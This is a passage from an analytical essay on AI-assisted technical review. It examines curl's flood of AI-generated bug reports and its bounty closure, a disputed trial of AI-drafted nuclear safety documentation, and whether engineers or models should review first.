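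The other uneven comparison matters more in practice. The 90% for the engineer who goes first is based on a full schedule, while the 68% includes a 40% cut in time. The figures are 90% and 70% if both have the full time, but about 67% and 68% if both lose 40% of it. So in this model, having the engineer go first helps only if managers leave enough time for an independent analysis.

The model also leaves out hallucinated findings. In it, the AI lists only real hazards, and the engineer keeps them all. False findings would take up even more of the engineer's attention, so including them would probably make the draft-first arrangement look worse.

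### What overload did to curl

The curl project, which has closed its bug bounty program, has described in unusual detail how security reports overloaded its maintainers. In *Death by a thousand slops* (2025), its founder and lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, wrote that the program had paid over $90,000 for 81 genuine vulnerabilities since 2019. By early July 2025, only about 5% of that year's reports had proved genuine. At about two reports a week, the maintainers were working through about ten weeks of reports for each real flaw.

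Stenberg classed about 20% of the reports as "AI slop", so only a minority of the invalid reports were obviously AI-generated. He suspected AI use in many of the others but could not be sure. According to the news site LWN, the maintainers tried several remedies before giving up. They required reporters to declare AI use, which worked for three or four reports before people stopped admitting it. Banned reporters could open new accounts, and public shaming helped only somewhat.

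Stenberg's *The end of the curl bug-bounty* (2026) announced that the scheme would end on January 31, as "an attempt to reduce the terror reporting". His posts confirm the closure and its purpose, and give a rate of about 5%, close to the "below 5%" in *Refute-or-Promote*. They do not show how much of the fall was due to AI.

The false reports then largely stopped. In *High-Quality Chaos* (April 2026), Stenberg put the confirmed rate at 15% to 16%, at or slightly above its level before AI, although almost every report now involved AI. Ending the rewards probably discouraged people from sending guesses. But the models may also have improved, and the project had changed its reporting platform, so these figures don't show how much each factor contributed.

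The reports got better, but the workload did not fall because there were more of them. By May the project was receiving more than one a day, and Stenberg (2026) wrote in *The pressure* that he was spending almost all his days on them. In *Daniel's week* of May 18, 2026, he mentioned 18 reports within 24 hours. Two years earlier, the project had received that many in two months.

The maintainers then refused all vulnerability reports for July, except from customers with paid support, as Stenberg announced in *curl summer of bliss* (2026). They felt relieved within days, according to his *What the bliss taught us* (2026), but he did not yet know whether attackers had gained from the pause. The feared backlog did not arrive. Stenberg's *Daniel's week* of August 8, 2026 lists seven reports in the first week back, one of them a confirmed low-severity vulnerability.

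A later batch shows why accurate findings can still overload a team. In November 2026, Anthropic's scanning service sent curl 45 claimed vulnerabilities at once. Stenberg, in *curl on OSS-Scanner*, reports the maintainers' verdicts:

| Verdict | Findings |
|---|---|
| Vulnerability | 5 |
| Ordinary bug | 36 |
| Not a bug | 3 |
| Completely wrong | 1 |

The wrong finding had the problem backwards, and its proposed fix would have introduced the vulnerability it described. Precision was 11% counting only vulnerabilities and 91% counting any real bug, so most of the errors overstated the importance of a real bug. AI reports often describe combinations of options that no real program is likely to use, and a reviewer that knew how people use curl would have ranked them lower. An earlier AI scan listed five "confirmed" vulnerabilities, and Stenberg accepted one of them.

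At the time of the November post, the maintainers still had eleven of the reported bugs to fix, and Stenberg was considering leaving the service if the findings stayed this trivial. Even true findings can exhaust a team, so limiting the minor ones may help more than improving precision further. The curl figures don't measure alarm fatigue in the strict sense, because they don't show whether tired maintainers dismissed more real flaws.

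### The dispute over nuclear safety documents

Before a nuclear reactor can operate, its developers must describe the plant, analyse possible accidents and argue that it is safe. The US National Reactor Innovation Center, at Idaho National Laboratory, tested whether AI could draft part of this material. Supporters and critics of AI drafting disagree about whether expert review is enough to make the drafts safe to use.

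For *Evaluation of AI-Enabled Digital Documented Safety Analysis*, Sinha Roy, Sandhu and colleagues (February 2026) had a Microsoft tool running GPT-4o write one chapter about a test facility with a hypothetical gas-cooled reactor. The chapter describes the plant and outlines the safety case, but contains no detailed accident analysis. After nuclear safety analysts reviewed it, the researchers concluded that it was an acceptable first draft and would save about 50% of the writing time.

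The reviewers also found serious errors. The draft described boric acid control and emergency core cooling, which belong to other types of reactor. One reviewer objected to a power of 600 megawatts for a facility that can host at most 20 megawatts. In a separate test on one section, the tool gave a leakage limit of 10,500 cubic centimetres per second, but the limit in the source document was 5,500.

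Newer models did better on that section. Sinha Roy and colleagues rated each model's output from 1 to 5 on four measures of quality. The GPT-4o tool averaged 2.5, GPT-5.2 averaged 3.3 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 averaged 5. Both newer models stated the leakage limit correctly, but GPT-5.2 left out the reactor protection system. A reader who only checks the text for errors could miss that omission.

The evidence for the draft's usefulness is weak. The reviewers estimated the 50% saving, and nobody timed the work with and without the draft. Nobody knew how many errors the chapter contained, so the comments cannot show what share the reviewers caught. The document format was also new, and there was no approved chapter to compare with the draft.

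In *Ban the Use of AI in the Nuclear-Energy Permitting Process*, the AI Now Institute, a policy research organisation, urges the US government to forbid such use, arguing that even tiny errors could lead to catastrophe. Guerra and Khlaaf make a fuller case in *Fission for Algorithms*, with several arguments of unequal strength.

Their evidence on accuracy is the weakest. They cite a test in which GPT-4o and Claude answered fewer than half of the factual questions correctly, and contrast this with the 95% to 99% reliability expected of nuclear systems. The models in that test are old and had no project documents to consult. The comparison also sets the share of questions a model answers correctly against how dependably equipment works, which are different quantities. The errors in the Idaho draft are better evidence for their concern.

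Guerra and Khlaaf also expect reviewers to trust convincing text too much, and argue that review careful enough to prevent this would take longer than writing the document without AI. They cite an experiment by Becker and colleagues (2025) in which AI tools made experienced programmers 19% slower. The analysts in Idaho expected AI to save time. Neither group has measured the time for nuclear documents, since Guerra and Khlaaf rely on a study of early-2025 programming tools and the analysts rely on an estimate.

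They also cite a 2025 review for NASA by Graydon and Lehman, who found no studies of how automation affects the people supervising safety arguments, or of what the different methods cost. The lack of studies is a good reason to run trials before relying on AI drafts, but it is not evidence that the drafts make plants less safe.

Guerra and Khlaaf's best argument is that licensing exists to make sure the people responsible for a plant understand and control its risks. Producing the documents is a means to that end, and a more accurate model would not give the operator this understanding. Sinha Roy and colleagues count it as an advantage that the team producing the draft was not made up of nuclear safety specialists. Guerra and Khlaaf would see that as the problem, even if specialists review the result.

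This argument is strong for hazard analysis but weak for formatting and cross-references, because engineers learn little about the plant from those tasks. It therefore supports keeping AI out of the core reasoning, but not banning generative AI throughout permitting. Guerra and Khlaaf also raise risks to nuclear secrets, which are a separate reason for restrictions and would remain even if the reviews improved.

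Regulators already use AI too. *Artificial intelligence is cutting months off nuclear licensing review times, official says* (Graham, 2026) reports this claim from Basia Sall, deputy chief AI officer at the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission. Reviewers may finish sooner because they waste less effort or because they check less carefully, and we can't tell which from the time saved alone. If applicants and regulators use similar models, they may also miss the same errors.

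A trial could settle much of the dispute. Two groups of analysts would prepare the same chapter, one starting from an AI draft and the other without one. Researchers would record the hours each group spent and count the errors and omissions left in its chapter. They could then question both groups about the plant to see which understood it better.

### Who should review first?

For questions of judgement, such as what could go wrong or whether a design suits its purpose, the evidence favours having an expert write an independent review before seeing the model's findings. This evidence is indirect and comes from Siddique's theory, research on how people use automation, and the usability researchers' rule that evaluators should work separately. The team can also compare the two reviews to see what the model adds, which can be a lot, since GPT-4 found many interface problems that experienced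 practitioners had missed.

This way, the expert saves no time on the first pass. For routine lookups, such as comparing hundreds of pins with their datasheets, the model can reasonably go first, because an engineer may never get through them all alone but can quickly check each limit the model quotes.

| Work | Who starts | What the other does |
|---|---|---|
| Hazards, purpose, trade-offs and severity | the engineer, alone and in writing | the model looks for gaps, and the engineer checks each addition |
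| Datasheet limits, connections and explicit requirements | the model, quoting its source | the engineer checks the quotations and a sample of the items that the model passed |
| Formatting and cross-references | the model | the engineer checks that the meaning has not changed |
| Approval | the engineer | nothing |

The team should record who contributed each finding. Siddique points out that two failure analyses can look identical even when one reflects independent thought and the other is a lightly edited AI draft. To avoid the problems curl had, the model should also list the most serious findings first and put minor ones in a separate list that nobody has to clear before approval.

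A team can measure both dangers on its own staff by mixing a few findings already known to be true or false into ordinary reviews. If engineers accept many of the false ones, they are relying on the model too much. If they dismiss more of the true ones as the list gets longer, they are seeing too many findings.
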